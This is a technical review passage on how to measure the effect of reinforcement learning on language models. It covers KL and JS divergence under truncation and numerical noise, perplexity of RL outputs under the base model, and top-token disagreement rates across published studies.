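Some studies compare truncated distributions, either to save memory or to match the sampler. With top-p at 0.95, the RL model keeps only "Wait" at a switching position, with probability 1. The base model keeps "So", "Wait" and "But", and rescaling raises "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.204. KL(RL, base) is then log(1/0.204), or 1.59 nats, up from 1.34 without truncation. KL(base, RL) is infinite, because the base model gives "So" a positive probability and the truncated RL model gives it zero. Replacing zeros with a tiny number makes the result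 finite, but that result depends on the number chosen. KL(base, RL) is about 10 nats with one millionth and about 18 with one ten-billionth.

At the 0.7 cutoff in *Sparse but Critical*, both models keep only "So" at a sharpening position, so their truncated distributions are identical and the JS divergence falls from 0.09 to zero. All twenty sharpening positions would count as unchanged. This accurately describes text sampled at top-p 0.7, where both models would always write "So", but it understates how far training has moved the full distributions.

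Truncation can also exaggerate the divergence. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, and the RL model gives them 0.69 and 0.31. The JS divergence of the full distributions is about 0.0002 nats. Truncating at top-p 0.7 keeps one token for the base model and both for the RL model, which raises the JS divergence to 0.12, above the paper's 0.1 threshold.

The paper's appendix checks whether truncation affects its conclusions. It repeats the sampling at top-p 0.8 and 0.9. It also keeps the sampling at 0.7 but computes JS divergence from estimates of the full distributions, for both the DAPO and SimpleRL models. In each case the great majority of positions still had near-zero divergence, which is good evidence that truncation did not create the sparsity. The appendix plots these comparisons as curves but gives no revised percentages, so the 83% and 98% figures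 are for the 0.7 setting and may be somewhat different without truncation.

Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the twenty most probable, whatever their total probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a top-k version of KL divergence for training. For measurement, a simple safeguard is to take the RL model's top k tokens, look up the base model's probabilities for them, and pool all other tokens into one category. Pooling never increases KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full value and is never infinite. At a switching position, k = 2 gives 1.343 nats, compared with 1.345 for the full sum.

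### Numerical noise

A model compared with itself can show a KL divergence above zero when two programs compute its probabilities. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two can load the same parameters and still give the same token different probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists three ways such programs differ: the order of summation in the attention layers, the precision of stored numbers, and the points at which they round intermediate results.

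*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared log-probabilities from the training and inference programs along one sentence of a solution to an AIME problem. Both programs ran the same Qwen3-8B weights in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but their log-probabilities clearly differed, and at some positions so did the top token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also used Qwen3-8B and found a nonzero KL divergence between the two programs throughout an RL run. When both used the same numerical routines, their probabilities matched bit for bit, so the divergence was exactly zero.

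*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful measurement for setting a noise floor. The paper compares a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with a version of it that had undergone RL. With standard BF16 software, the mismatch between the generating and training programs averaged 0.0008 nats per token. The KL divergence of the distilled model from its RL version was 0.0965 nats per token, more than a hundred times as large. Numerical noise of this size therefore has little effect on an average KL estimate.

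The noise floor matters more for single positions. When two distributions are nearly equal, the KL divergence is about half the average squared log ratio, so 0.0008 nats corresponds to a typical difference of 0.04 in a token's log-probability, or about 4% in its probability. A difference of that size at one position is no evidence that training changed anything there. JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence when distributions are this close, so its floor is around 0.0002 nats. The 0.1 threshold in *Sparse but Critical* is far above that, but a study that treated every nonzero value as a change would be counting noise. Truncation can also push noise over a threshold, because a 4% difference is enough to move a token's probability from 0.71 to below 0.69, as in the example above.

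The floor also depends on the software settings. Some systems save memory by quantizing the model, or storing its numbers in eight or four bits. When Yu and colleagues did this in every layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rose to 0.56–0.68 nats per token, about six or seven times the divergence that RL had produced. Most of it came from the first layer's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Keeping that cache in BF16 cut one estimate from 0.52 to 0.0037. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a mismatch of only about 0.01 under eight-bit quantization of every layer, so a floor measured on one model may not apply to another. The safest check is to score the same weights twice, once with each program and setting used in the study, and to treat a position as changed only if its divergence exceeds nearly all the values from that check.

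The final subtraction also introduces rounding errors. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that two log-probabilities can round to the same value before subtraction, which turns a small difference into zero. The positive and negative terms of the KL sum also nearly cancel, so small errors in them can exceed the result. In 32-bit arithmetic these errors affect only tiny divergences, but they grow at lower precision. In BF16, neighboring values between −2 and −4 are 0.016 apart, so researchers should store log-probabilities in 32 bits even if the model runs in 16.

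### What to report with a KL figure

Researchers reporting a KL figure should state its direction, the text scored, the method of averaging, and whether they computed it from the full vocabulary, a truncated one (with the cutoff and any rescaling), or sampled tokens (with the estimator named). They should also report the sampling settings, including the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw unless it is 1. They should give the software and number format, along with the divergence these produce between two runs of the same weights. Finally, they should confirm that both models scored the stored token sequence itself, because converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens.

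For the invented example, a complete statement might read: "KL(RL, base) is 0.11 nats per token, pooled over 1.3 million tokens in 200 responses that the RL model wrote at temperature 1 without truncation. We summed over the full vocabulary and ran both models in BF16 with the same software. Scoring the RL model twice gave a KL of 0.0008 nats per token between the two runs."

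## Perplexity of RL outputs under the base model

Unlike KL divergence, perplexity under the base model requires only the base model to score the text. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. The average surprisal per token, measured in nats, is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was one half.

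### Two problems from the AIME

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to test whether RLVR teaches a model new ways to reason. They picked two problems at random from the 2024 AIME. Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its SimpleRL-trained version each wrote 16 responses per problem from the same prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote 8 responses for comparison. They then computed the perplexity of each response under the base model. The perplexities of the RL model's responses closely matched the lower portion of the range for the base model's own responses.

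Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model is highly likely to generate responses like the RL model's, and that the reasoning paths in those responses are already in its sampling distribution. In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, they observe that the RL model's responses are not surprising under the base model and infer that these responses already exist in its distribution.

The paper also compares which problems the models solve before and after RL. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a range of problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where RL had started from an instruction-tuned model, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those. But two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so the argument that they share reasoning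 paths relies on the perplexity result.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

Perplexity under the base model mixes two quantities, and only one of them measures distance. Hold a prefix fixed, and let $p$ be the RL model's next-token distribution and $q$ the base model's. The RL model draws token $v$ with probability $p(v)$, so the average surprisal under the base model is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) + \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p, q).$$

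Averaging over all tokens in text that the RL model wrote gives

$$\text{log-perplexity of RL text under the base model} = \text{RL model's entropy} + \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{RL}, \mathrm{base}),$$

with every term in nats per token. For text that the base model wrote, the KL term is zero and the log-perplexity is just the base model's entropy. RL text therefore has a lower perplexity than base text whenever the KL divergence is smaller than the drop in entropy. A model that becomes much more confident can move a long way from its base and still write text that the base model predicts better than its own.

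This happens in the invented example. If both models' texts contain the same mix of positions, the figures are:

| Text | Writer's entropy | KL from base | Log-perplexity under base | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| RL model's | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.20 |

The average combines opposite changes at the two kinds of position. At a sharpening position, mean surprisal falls from 0.85 nats on base text to 0.40 on RL text, because the RL model nearly always writes "So". At a switching position, it rises to 1.58. There are five times as many sharpening positions, so the average falls. Even if RL switched the top token at nine of the 24 uncertain positions and sharpened the other 15, its text would still have lower perplexity than base text.

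Entropy figures elsewhere in Yue and colleagues' paper suggest how large a KL divergence this result allows. On AMC23, an easier competition set, the SimpleRL model's output entropy at a temperature of 0.6 was 0.22 nats, against about 0.47 for the base model. If the drop on the two AIME problems was similar, their result would be consistent with a KL divergence of up to 0.25 nats per token, more than twice the figure in the invented example. Over 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of the two base-model solutions printed in the paper, that would come to 250 nats.

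Some RL recipes raise entropy instead, which biases the comparison the other way. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured average token entropy on five mathematics benchmarks. Entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.16 nats for Skywork-OR1-7B, whose starting model was distilled from a stronger reasoning model, but rose from 0.18 to 0.29 nats for a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model. Because KL divergence is never negative, text sampled from that DAPO model at temperature 1 should have a perplexity of at least about 1.34 under its base model, compared with about 1.20 for the base model's own text. Treating high perplexity as a sign of new reasoning would therefore mean crediting the DAPO model with new reasoning just because it is less confident.

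Sampling settings also matter, because lowering the temperature removes unlikely tokens from the text before scoring. In the invented example, the 24 uncertain positions contribute 20.4 nats of surprisal on base text and 14.3 on RL text. Sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 changes these to 11.9 and 13.6 if the base model still scores at temperature 1, making the RL text more surprising than the base text. Yue and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments. If they also used them for the perplexity study, the base text had already lost many of its least probable tokens, and the finding that the RL text still fell in the lower part of the range is somewhat more meaningful.

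### What a low average leaves open

Like mean KL divergence, mean surprisal falls when a response gains text that is easy to predict. For example, suppose a 1,000-token solution has a mean surprisal of 0.24 nats. If training adds 500 tokens that repeat phrases from the question, at 0.01 nats each, the mean drops to 0.16 nats and the perplexity drops from 1.27 to 1.18. Yet the base model still assigns the original 1,000 tokens the same probability, and the whole response is slightly less probable than before.

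This is a realistic worry, since RL can make responses much longer, but base models also produce predictable filler. Zhang and colleagues found that 6.7% of AIME responses from Qwen3-4B-Base ended in repetition, and a model predicts a loop very well once it has started. Padding can therefore lower the perplexity of either model's text. Finding out which model's text it affects more would require comparing total surprisal per response or scoring the reasoning steps without the restatements.

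A second problem is the phrase "highly likely to be generated". At 0.18 nats per token, a 6,500-token response from the RL model has a probability of about $10^{-510}$ under the base model, while a typical base response of the same length has a probability of about $10^{-684}$. The base model therefore gives a typical RL response a far higher probability than one of its own, but it almost never generates such responses because there are far fewer of them. An entropy of 0.07 nats per token corresponds to roughly $10^{200}$ typical RL responses, so their total probability under the base model is about $10^{-310}$. Up to rounding, the negative natural log of this probability is the same 710 nats as the KL divergence.

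The "So" example also shows, on a small scale, that the most probable text can be quite different from the text a model usually writes. Writing "So" at all 24 uncertain positions would give the lowest possible perplexity at those positions. The base model chooses "So" with a probability of 0.7 each time, so it makes that choice at all 24 in only about one response in 5,200.

The figure of $10^{-310}$ doesn't refute what Yue and colleagues say about reasoning paths, since much of the KL divergence may come from wording and layout. But perplexity can't separate reasoning from phrasing, because different arguments may have the same perplexity and rewording an argument may change its perplexity. To separate them, someone has to read the solutions and sort them by their reasoning.

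Perplexity also hides small numbers of decisive tokens because it averages over the whole response. If the base model gave one token in a 6,500-token response a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the perplexity from 1.200 to only 1.203. Five such tokens would raise it to 1.213, although the chance of the base model writing all five is $10^{-30}$. But an improbable token may be trivial, such as an unusual variable name, and checking that requires looking at individual tokens.

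### Which model writes and which model scores

"The perplexity of the RL model's outputs" is ambiguous unless the paper names the scoring model. With two writers and two scorers there are four possibilities, and in the invented example they all give different values:

| Text | Scored by the base model | Scored by the RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| RL model's | 1.20 | 1.07 |

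The 1.07 is the RL model's perplexity on its own text. It is the exponential of the model's entropy, so it measures the model's confidence, and calculating it doesn't involve the base model. It would be the same if RL had made the model equally confident about different tokens. A fall in it during training is therefore no evidence that the RL model's outputs were probable under the base model.

Notation can cause the same confusion. In Yue and colleagues' formula, the subscript on PPL names the model that scores the text, while in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) it names the model that wrote the text. So "PPL" with the subscript "base" can refer to the left-hand column of the table in one paper and the top row in the other.

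### How perplexity changes during training

Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of MATH-500 to track perplexity during RLVR training. Responses sampled from successive checkpoints became steadily more probable under the base model, while the base model's own responses, including correct ones, became less probable under the RL model. They concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on the responses that were already most probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct.

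The identity helps to interpret both curves. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the KL divergence is zero and the log-perplexity equals the base model's entropy. KL divergence can only rise from there. If the perplexity of RL text under the base model then falls, the RL model's entropy must have dropped by more than the KL divergence grew. The first curve therefore shows the RL model's increasing confidence, and reading it as a distance would wrongly suggest that the model was moving closer to the base model.

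The second curve is a better measure of distance. The text stays fixed while the scoring model changes, so the log-perplexity is the base model's constant entropy plus KL(base, RL), and any increase is an increase in KL divergence. In the invented example, the log-perplexity of base text rises from 0.24 under the base model to 0.44 under the RL model, a difference equal to the KL(base, RL) of 0.20 nats calculated earlier.

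Estimating KL divergence this way requires an unfiltered sample of base text at temperature 1, so the curve for correct responses alone doesn't measure it. It also requires averaging log-perplexities, pooled over tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead average the perplexities of individual responses, which gives extra weight to the most surprising ones. For two equally long responses with log-perplexities of 0.1 and 0.5, the average perplexity is 1.38, while the exponential of the average log-perplexity is 1.35.

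They also divided the problems by outcome. The correct solutions had mostly been probable under the base model for problems where RL improved accuracy, but had started with low probability for problems where accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the model rarely samples an improbable correct solution, so that solution rarely earns a reward. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the problem provides no learning signal in that round.

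Qwen2.5-Math models, which reason sometimes in code and sometimes in ordinary prose, illustrate the effect. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code during RLVR. But on Minerva, a benchmark of technical problems, code had initially been more accurate. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on Minerva from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The perplexity of RL text under the base model cannot reveal this kind of loss, because it covers only the text that the RL model still writes.

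### Results on more problems and on search agents

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, repeats the likelihood comparison on MATH-500, a much broader test than two AIME problems. It plots the average log-probability per token under Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three sets of responses: ordinary samples from that base model, samples from a GRPO-trained model, and samples drawn by a training-free method called power sampling. This method draws whole responses from the base model with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$, and an $\alpha$ above 1 favors responses that are probable as a whole.

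The GRPO responses clustered heavily at the highest-likelihood peak, and the power sampling responses were almost as likely. This agrees with the finding of Yue and colleagues and makes it unlikely that their two problems were exceptions. It also supports the idea that the base model already gives good solutions relatively high probability, since a method that only resamples from the base model produces responses with nearly the same likelihood. But the objections to a per-token average apply to this plot too, and high likelihood is not the same as good reasoning. According to the paper, maximizing likelihood is not necessarily best, and Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling gave little or no gain over greedy decoding on AIME problems.

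Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, calculated perplexity separately for different parts of a response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They then used the starting model to calculate the perplexity of 200 successful responses from the RL model to these two-search questions, leaving out the paragraphs the search tool returned.

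| Part of the response | Mean surprisal (nats per token) | Perplexity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 0.73 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Reasoning and answers | 1.12 | 3.08 | 2.79 |

Zhai and colleagues infer that RL changed how the model reasons about the retrieved paragraphs more than what it searches for. The figures can't establish this without a baseline. Search queries mostly repeat names from the question or an earlier result, while reasoning can take many forms, so reasoning would probably have higher surprisal even without RL. To isolate the effect of RL, one could subtract the RL model's own entropy on each part from the surprisal under the base model, which gives an estimate of the KL divergence. That would require all of the RL model's responses, because selecting the successful ones changes the distribution.

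In another experiment in the same paper, Zhai and colleagues took the searches and results from one model and had the other write the answer. Replacing the starting model's reasoning with the RL model's raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and replacing its searches raised it by 1.8. With about 80 questions, the noise was around 4 points, so neither difference means much. They report a mild tilt toward better search planning, the opposite of what the perplexities suggested.

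### Does the base model use the same routes?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sorted solutions by their reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 16 responses from both the base and trained models to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the strategy in each response without access to the others. It then grouped the descriptions for each question into routes, with no information about which model wrote each response or whether the answer was right. Two responses follow the same route if they represent the problem in the same way and rely on the same main idea, even if their wording or arithmetic differs. A second language model checked the descriptions and the grouping.

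The RL model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7%) followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming question, the task is to find the places where one pattern occurs within a certain distance of another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list.

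This does not refute the claim that all of the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, because 16 samples are too few to show that a path is absent. A path that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Even for the binary-search question, zero out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. RL clearly made binary search much more common on that question, from at most about one response in six to about two in three, but the base model may well have used it occasionally.

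The 12.7% also needs a baseline, because a second set of 16 base responses would contain some routes missing from the first set by chance. If each question had, on average, one route that appeared exactly once among the 16 responses, about 6% of new base responses would follow an unseen route. RL accounts for only the part of the 12.7% that exceeds such a baseline. Hundreds or thousands of base samples per question would make the test much stronger, though sorting them would take more work.

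### Does RL add solvable problems?

Wu and colleagues used thousands of samples, but they compared only final answers, not reasoning. They define a model's empirical support as the correct answers to which it assigns more than some very small probability. In practice, they count an answer if it appears within a fixed number of samples, up to 8,192 for mathematics and 16,384 for some logic puzzles. They then group problems by whether both models, only the base model, only the RL model, or neither finds the answer.

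The main test case was ProRL, a long RL run that started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second version of the RL model and the starting model both solved 2,388 problems. Only the RL model solved another 48, only the starting model solved another 175, and neither solved 793. RL therefore lost more than three problems for each one it gained. Losses also exceeded gains in every other model tested, though often by less. One 7-billion-parameter model lost 56 problems and gained 28, and a small Olmo model lost 104 and gained 83.

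These counts support Yue and colleagues' claim about which problems are solvable, but they don't directly support the claim about reasoning paths. Wu and colleagues count a problem as preserved even if the RL model reaches the starting model's answer by a completely new route. A gained problem also doesn't prove that the starting model could never solve it, because an answer with a probability of one in 8,192 per sample has a 37% chance of not appearing in 8,192 samples.

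Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per problem and found that the RL model solved two fewer AIME 2024 problems than the base model and two more AIME 2025 problems. Three of those four differences depended on only one to three correct responses, so counts of solved problems can change easily when correct responses are this rare.

Lucky guesses may also favor the base model. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that produces many different answers will sometimes reach the right one without a valid argument. Wu and colleagues found that the first version of ProRL gave a narrower range of final answers than its starting model, so it had fewer chances to guess correctly. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the base model's correct solutions to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such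 problems from GSM8K, and for five of the six such AIME problems they could clearly judge. Guessing therefore seems to explain few of the base model's successes, at least at the smaller sampling budgets they used.

Wu and colleagues also had ProRL and its starting model score solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two stronger models. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions was 8.76 under the starting model and 14.91 under ProRL, a difference of 0.53 nats per token. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Wu and colleagues interpret the increases as a sign that RL narrows the range of solutions to which a model assigns substantial probability, but they acknowledge that format differences contribute. Because neither of the models being compared wrote the solutions, the entropy-plus-KL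 identity doesn't apply, and the comparison measures how well each model predicts Claude's style as well as its reasoning.

Zhai and colleagues' search agents may be an exception to the pattern of losses. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, with 64 attempts at each, the RL model solved five that the starting model did not and failed one that the starting model solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can expand what an agent can do. But only six questions changed, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the RL model gained three and lost three.

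Larger gains appear on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that base models seldom solve. Cheng and colleagues found that RL training on mathematics raised the share of BoxNet puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Wu and colleagues also found gains on BoxNet, with a different model, and attribute them partly to formatting, because the starting model could do some of the task but often failed to give its answer in the form the checker required. A model that learns the required format can solve puzzles it never solved before, even if its reasoning doesn't change.

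## How often the two models prefer different tokens

Perplexity and mean KL divergence average over whole responses, so a few decisive tokens barely change them. The disagreement rate instead counts the positions where the two models, scoring the same response, have different most probable tokens, and divides that count by the total number of positions. In the invented example, the models' most probable tokens differ only at the 4 switching positions, so the rate is 4%. The calculation requires no threshold, estimator or choice of KL direction.

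Akgül and colleagues measured the disagreement rate for four pairs of models on the base model's greedy answers to the MATH-500 problems. They called a position "reranked" if the RL model's top token differed from the base model's but was still among the base model's five most probable, and "shifted" if it was outside those five. The disagreement rate is the share of positions that were either reranked or shifted.

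| Base model | RL algorithm | Reranked | Shifted | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 1.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 4.08% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.31% |

The paper's text gives the reranked share as 1.0% to 4.1% and reports no shifted positions, which doesn't match its table. That range does match the sums in the table's last column, so the text probably counts every disagreement as a reranking.

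The two Qwen2.5-7B rows differ by a factor of four even though both RL models started from the same base model. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the scored text should also be the same, and the difference must come from the training. One model was trained with GRPO on about 8,000 problems and the other with PPO on 57,000, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the difference.

### Similar names for different counts

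Some analyses compare the RL model's top token with the token the base model sampled, which may not be the base model's top token. Zhang and colleagues call a difference between the two compared tokens a "mismatch" and warn that it can occur even when the models' distributions are identical.

In the invented example, most of the mismatches come from the randomness of sampling. At an uncertain position, the base model writes "So" 70% of the time. If RL had changed nothing there, "So" would also be the RL model's top token, and the position would still count as a mismatch the other 30% of the time. Over all 100 positions, comparing the base model with itself would give a mismatch rate of about 8%, and comparing it with the RL model gives about 10%. This assumes that the base model splits its probability between two tokens at each of the 76 unchanged positions.

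Lowering the temperature reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At temperature 0.6, the base model would still write something other than "So" at 13% of the uncertain positions. Under greedy decoding, the base model always writes its top token, so mismatches and disagreements are the same. The rates from Akgül and colleagues avoid the problem because they come from greedy decoding.

Other studies count the positions where a divergence exceeds a threshold. In the example, the JS divergence is 0.33 at switching positions and 0.09 at sharpening positions, so the result depends heavily on where the threshold lies:

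| Count | Share of the 100 positions |
|---|---|
| RL model's top token differs from the base model's top token | 4% |
| RL model's top token differs from the token the base model sampled | about 10% |
| JS divergence above 0.1 | 4% |
| JS divergence above 0.05 | 24% |

The threshold of 0.1 gives the same result as the disagreement rate only because the JS divergence at the sharpening positions is just below 0.1. If RL had raised the probability of "So" from 0.70 to 1 at those positions, their divergence would be 0.12, and 24% of positions would exceed the threshold, while the disagreement rate would still be 4%. Truncating the distributions at top-p 0.7 reduces the divergence at the sharpening positions to zero, so 4% of positions exceed each threshold.

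In real models, the two distributions often have the same top token even where they diverge strongly. *Sparse but Critical* found that at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, around 30% of the RL model's top tokens were already the base model's top tokens. The paper's experiments on swapping tokens between models during generation used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen2.5-32B models and as low as 0.002 for a Mistral model, so the shares of positions above the threshold are not comparable between those experiments.

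The swapping experiments also show how often a swap changes the text. While the base model was generating, the program sampled a token from the RL model instead wherever the divergence exceeded the threshold. With the SimpleRL model on AIME 2024 problems, it did this for 7.58% of tokens, and the new token differed from the one the base model had sampled for 3.86% of tokens. With DAPO, the figures were 11.9% and 7.8%. These figures cover only the swaps needed to roughly match the RL model's accuracy, so they aren't rates for whole responses. Chance also affects the smaller figure in each pair, because two samples from similar distributions can differ.

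### Rates on different texts

Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement rate on text generated by both Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version. At each position, they gave both models the text so far and compared their top tokens. They used the RL model's top token where the two differed and otherwise sampled from the base model at temperature 0.6. The disagreement rate is therefore the share of tokens that came from the RL model.

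Over 1,920 responses to 120 AIME problems, the two models preferred different tokens about 4.0% of the time when all tokens were pooled and 4.5% when the rates of individual responses were averaged. The pooled figure is lower because long responses had lower rates and contributed more tokens. The average response contained about 250 disagreements. Correct responses had a lower rate than incorrect ones (3.96% against 4.67%), so a higher rate in a response was not a sign of better reasoning.

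Some of these disagreements don't change the text, because different tokens can stand for the same characters. In a subset of 38 successful responses, this was true of 373 of the 9,472 disagreements. If the share is the same in the other responses, excluding these cases lowers the pooled rate from 4.0% to about 3.8%.

The two models disagreed most often near the beginning of a response. The rate was 6.0% in the first tenth, fell to 3.1% in the eighth tenth, and rose to 3.8% in the last. *Sparse but Critical* found that JS divergence was also high at the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. The paper suggests that early changes affect the overall approach and late ones affect how the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely around this average, with large divergences scattered throughout.

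*Sparse but Critical* measured JS divergence instead, and found it near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Both RL models started from Qwen2.5-32B, and each wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. The remaining shares, under 17% and under 2%, are not disagreement rates, because they include positions where only the confidence changed. Disagreement could also be higher than these shares, because two nearly equally likely tokens can swap places with almost no divergence.

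| Study | Base model and training | Scored text | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters; GRPO or PPO | Base model's greedy answers to MATH-500 | Different top tokens | 1.04–4.08% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base; GRPO | Mixed responses to 120 AIME problems | Different top tokens | 4.0% pooled, 4.5% per response |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B; DAPO | RL model's responses to AIME 2024 | JS divergence above near zero | Under 17% |
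| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B; SimpleRL | RL model's responses to AIME 2024 | JS divergence above near zero | Under 2% |

The rows differ in too many ways for us to rank the models. For example, the first two studies both measured a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, but the rate was 2.3% in one and 4.0% in the other. The benchmark, the scored text and the training run all differ, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

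Results can differ even for the same pair of models. When the SimpleRL model wrote the text, fewer than 2% of positions had more than near-zero divergence, but in the swapping experiment on the same AIME problems, divergence exceeded 0.03 at 7.58% of positions. The base model wrote most of the text in the swapping experiment, which may have led to contexts where the two models differ more. The swapping figure also gives every response equal weight, which could explain part of the gap.

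### What the disagreement rate misses

Sharpening does not affect the disagreement rate, but it has a large effect on sampled text. In the example, the RL model writes "So" at all twenty sharpening positions in about two-thirds of its responses, compared with about one in 1,250 for the base model.

In the extreme case, RL might only sharpen the distributions, making every top token certain without changing any of them. The disagreement rate would be zero, but the RL model would always write the base model's greedy answer. In results from Zhang and colleagues, greedy decoding with Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.1% for sampling and 84.4% for the RL model. On AIME 2024, greedy decoding scored 16.7%, sampling 10.0% and the RL model 23.1%. Sharpening alone would therefore have produced little of the gain on MATH-500. It might have produced about half of the gain on AIME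 2024, though the greedy score comes from a single run on 30 problems.

The opposite error occurs at near-ties. Suppose the base model gives "Perhaps" a probability of 0.41 and "Maybe" 0.40, and RL swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.00025 nats, about a thousandth of its value at a sharpening position, but the position counts as a full disagreement. Rounding errors alone could cause the swap, because the two log-probabilities are 0.025 apart, less than the typical numerical noise of 0.04 described earlier.

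The count also weights every replacement equally, regardless of how much it changes the meaning. In the mixed responses, the RL model replaced "Perhaps" with "Maybe" 1,309 times and "So" with "Wait" 872 times. The most common replacement, which removed a paragraph break after a period, occurred 4,009 times. The 100 most frequent replacements make up only 16.9% of the total.

A token's identity is not enough to tell whether the two models' distributions differ greatly at its position. *Sparse but Critical* found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but that divergence was low at most positions where "the" appeared.

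### Disagreement and the base model's uncertainty

Disagreements mostly occur where the base model was already uncertain. Akgül and colleagues divided the base model's average entropy at reranked positions by its average at positions where the top token stayed the same. The ratio was 7.58 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8.27 for the 7-billion-parameter model after GRPO, 9.41 for the same model after PPO, and 12.63 for Qwen3-4B.

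These ratios can be high even if the models usually agree where the base model is uncertain. In the invented example, the base model's entropy is 0.85 nats at the positions where the top token changes and averages 0.22 at the other 96, a ratio of almost 4. Yet the top token changes at only 4 of the 24 uncertain positions. The average for the other 96 is low because most text is easy to predict.

Another result from Akgül and colleagues suggests that real models behave similarly. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an entropy threshold of 1.4 nats selected 5.2% of tokens, while the disagreement rate was 2.11%. Even if all the disagreements were above that threshold, both models would have the same top token at about three in five of the selected positions. This is only a rough estimate because the two percentages may come from different texts.

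Top-token changes are linked to entropy partly because a more confident prediction takes a larger change to reverse. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.70 and the next 0.20, KL(RL, base) must be at least 0.16 nats for the second token to overtake the first. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the minimum is 1.61 nats. Even if training changed all positions by similar amounts, the top token would therefore change mainly where the base model was uncertain.

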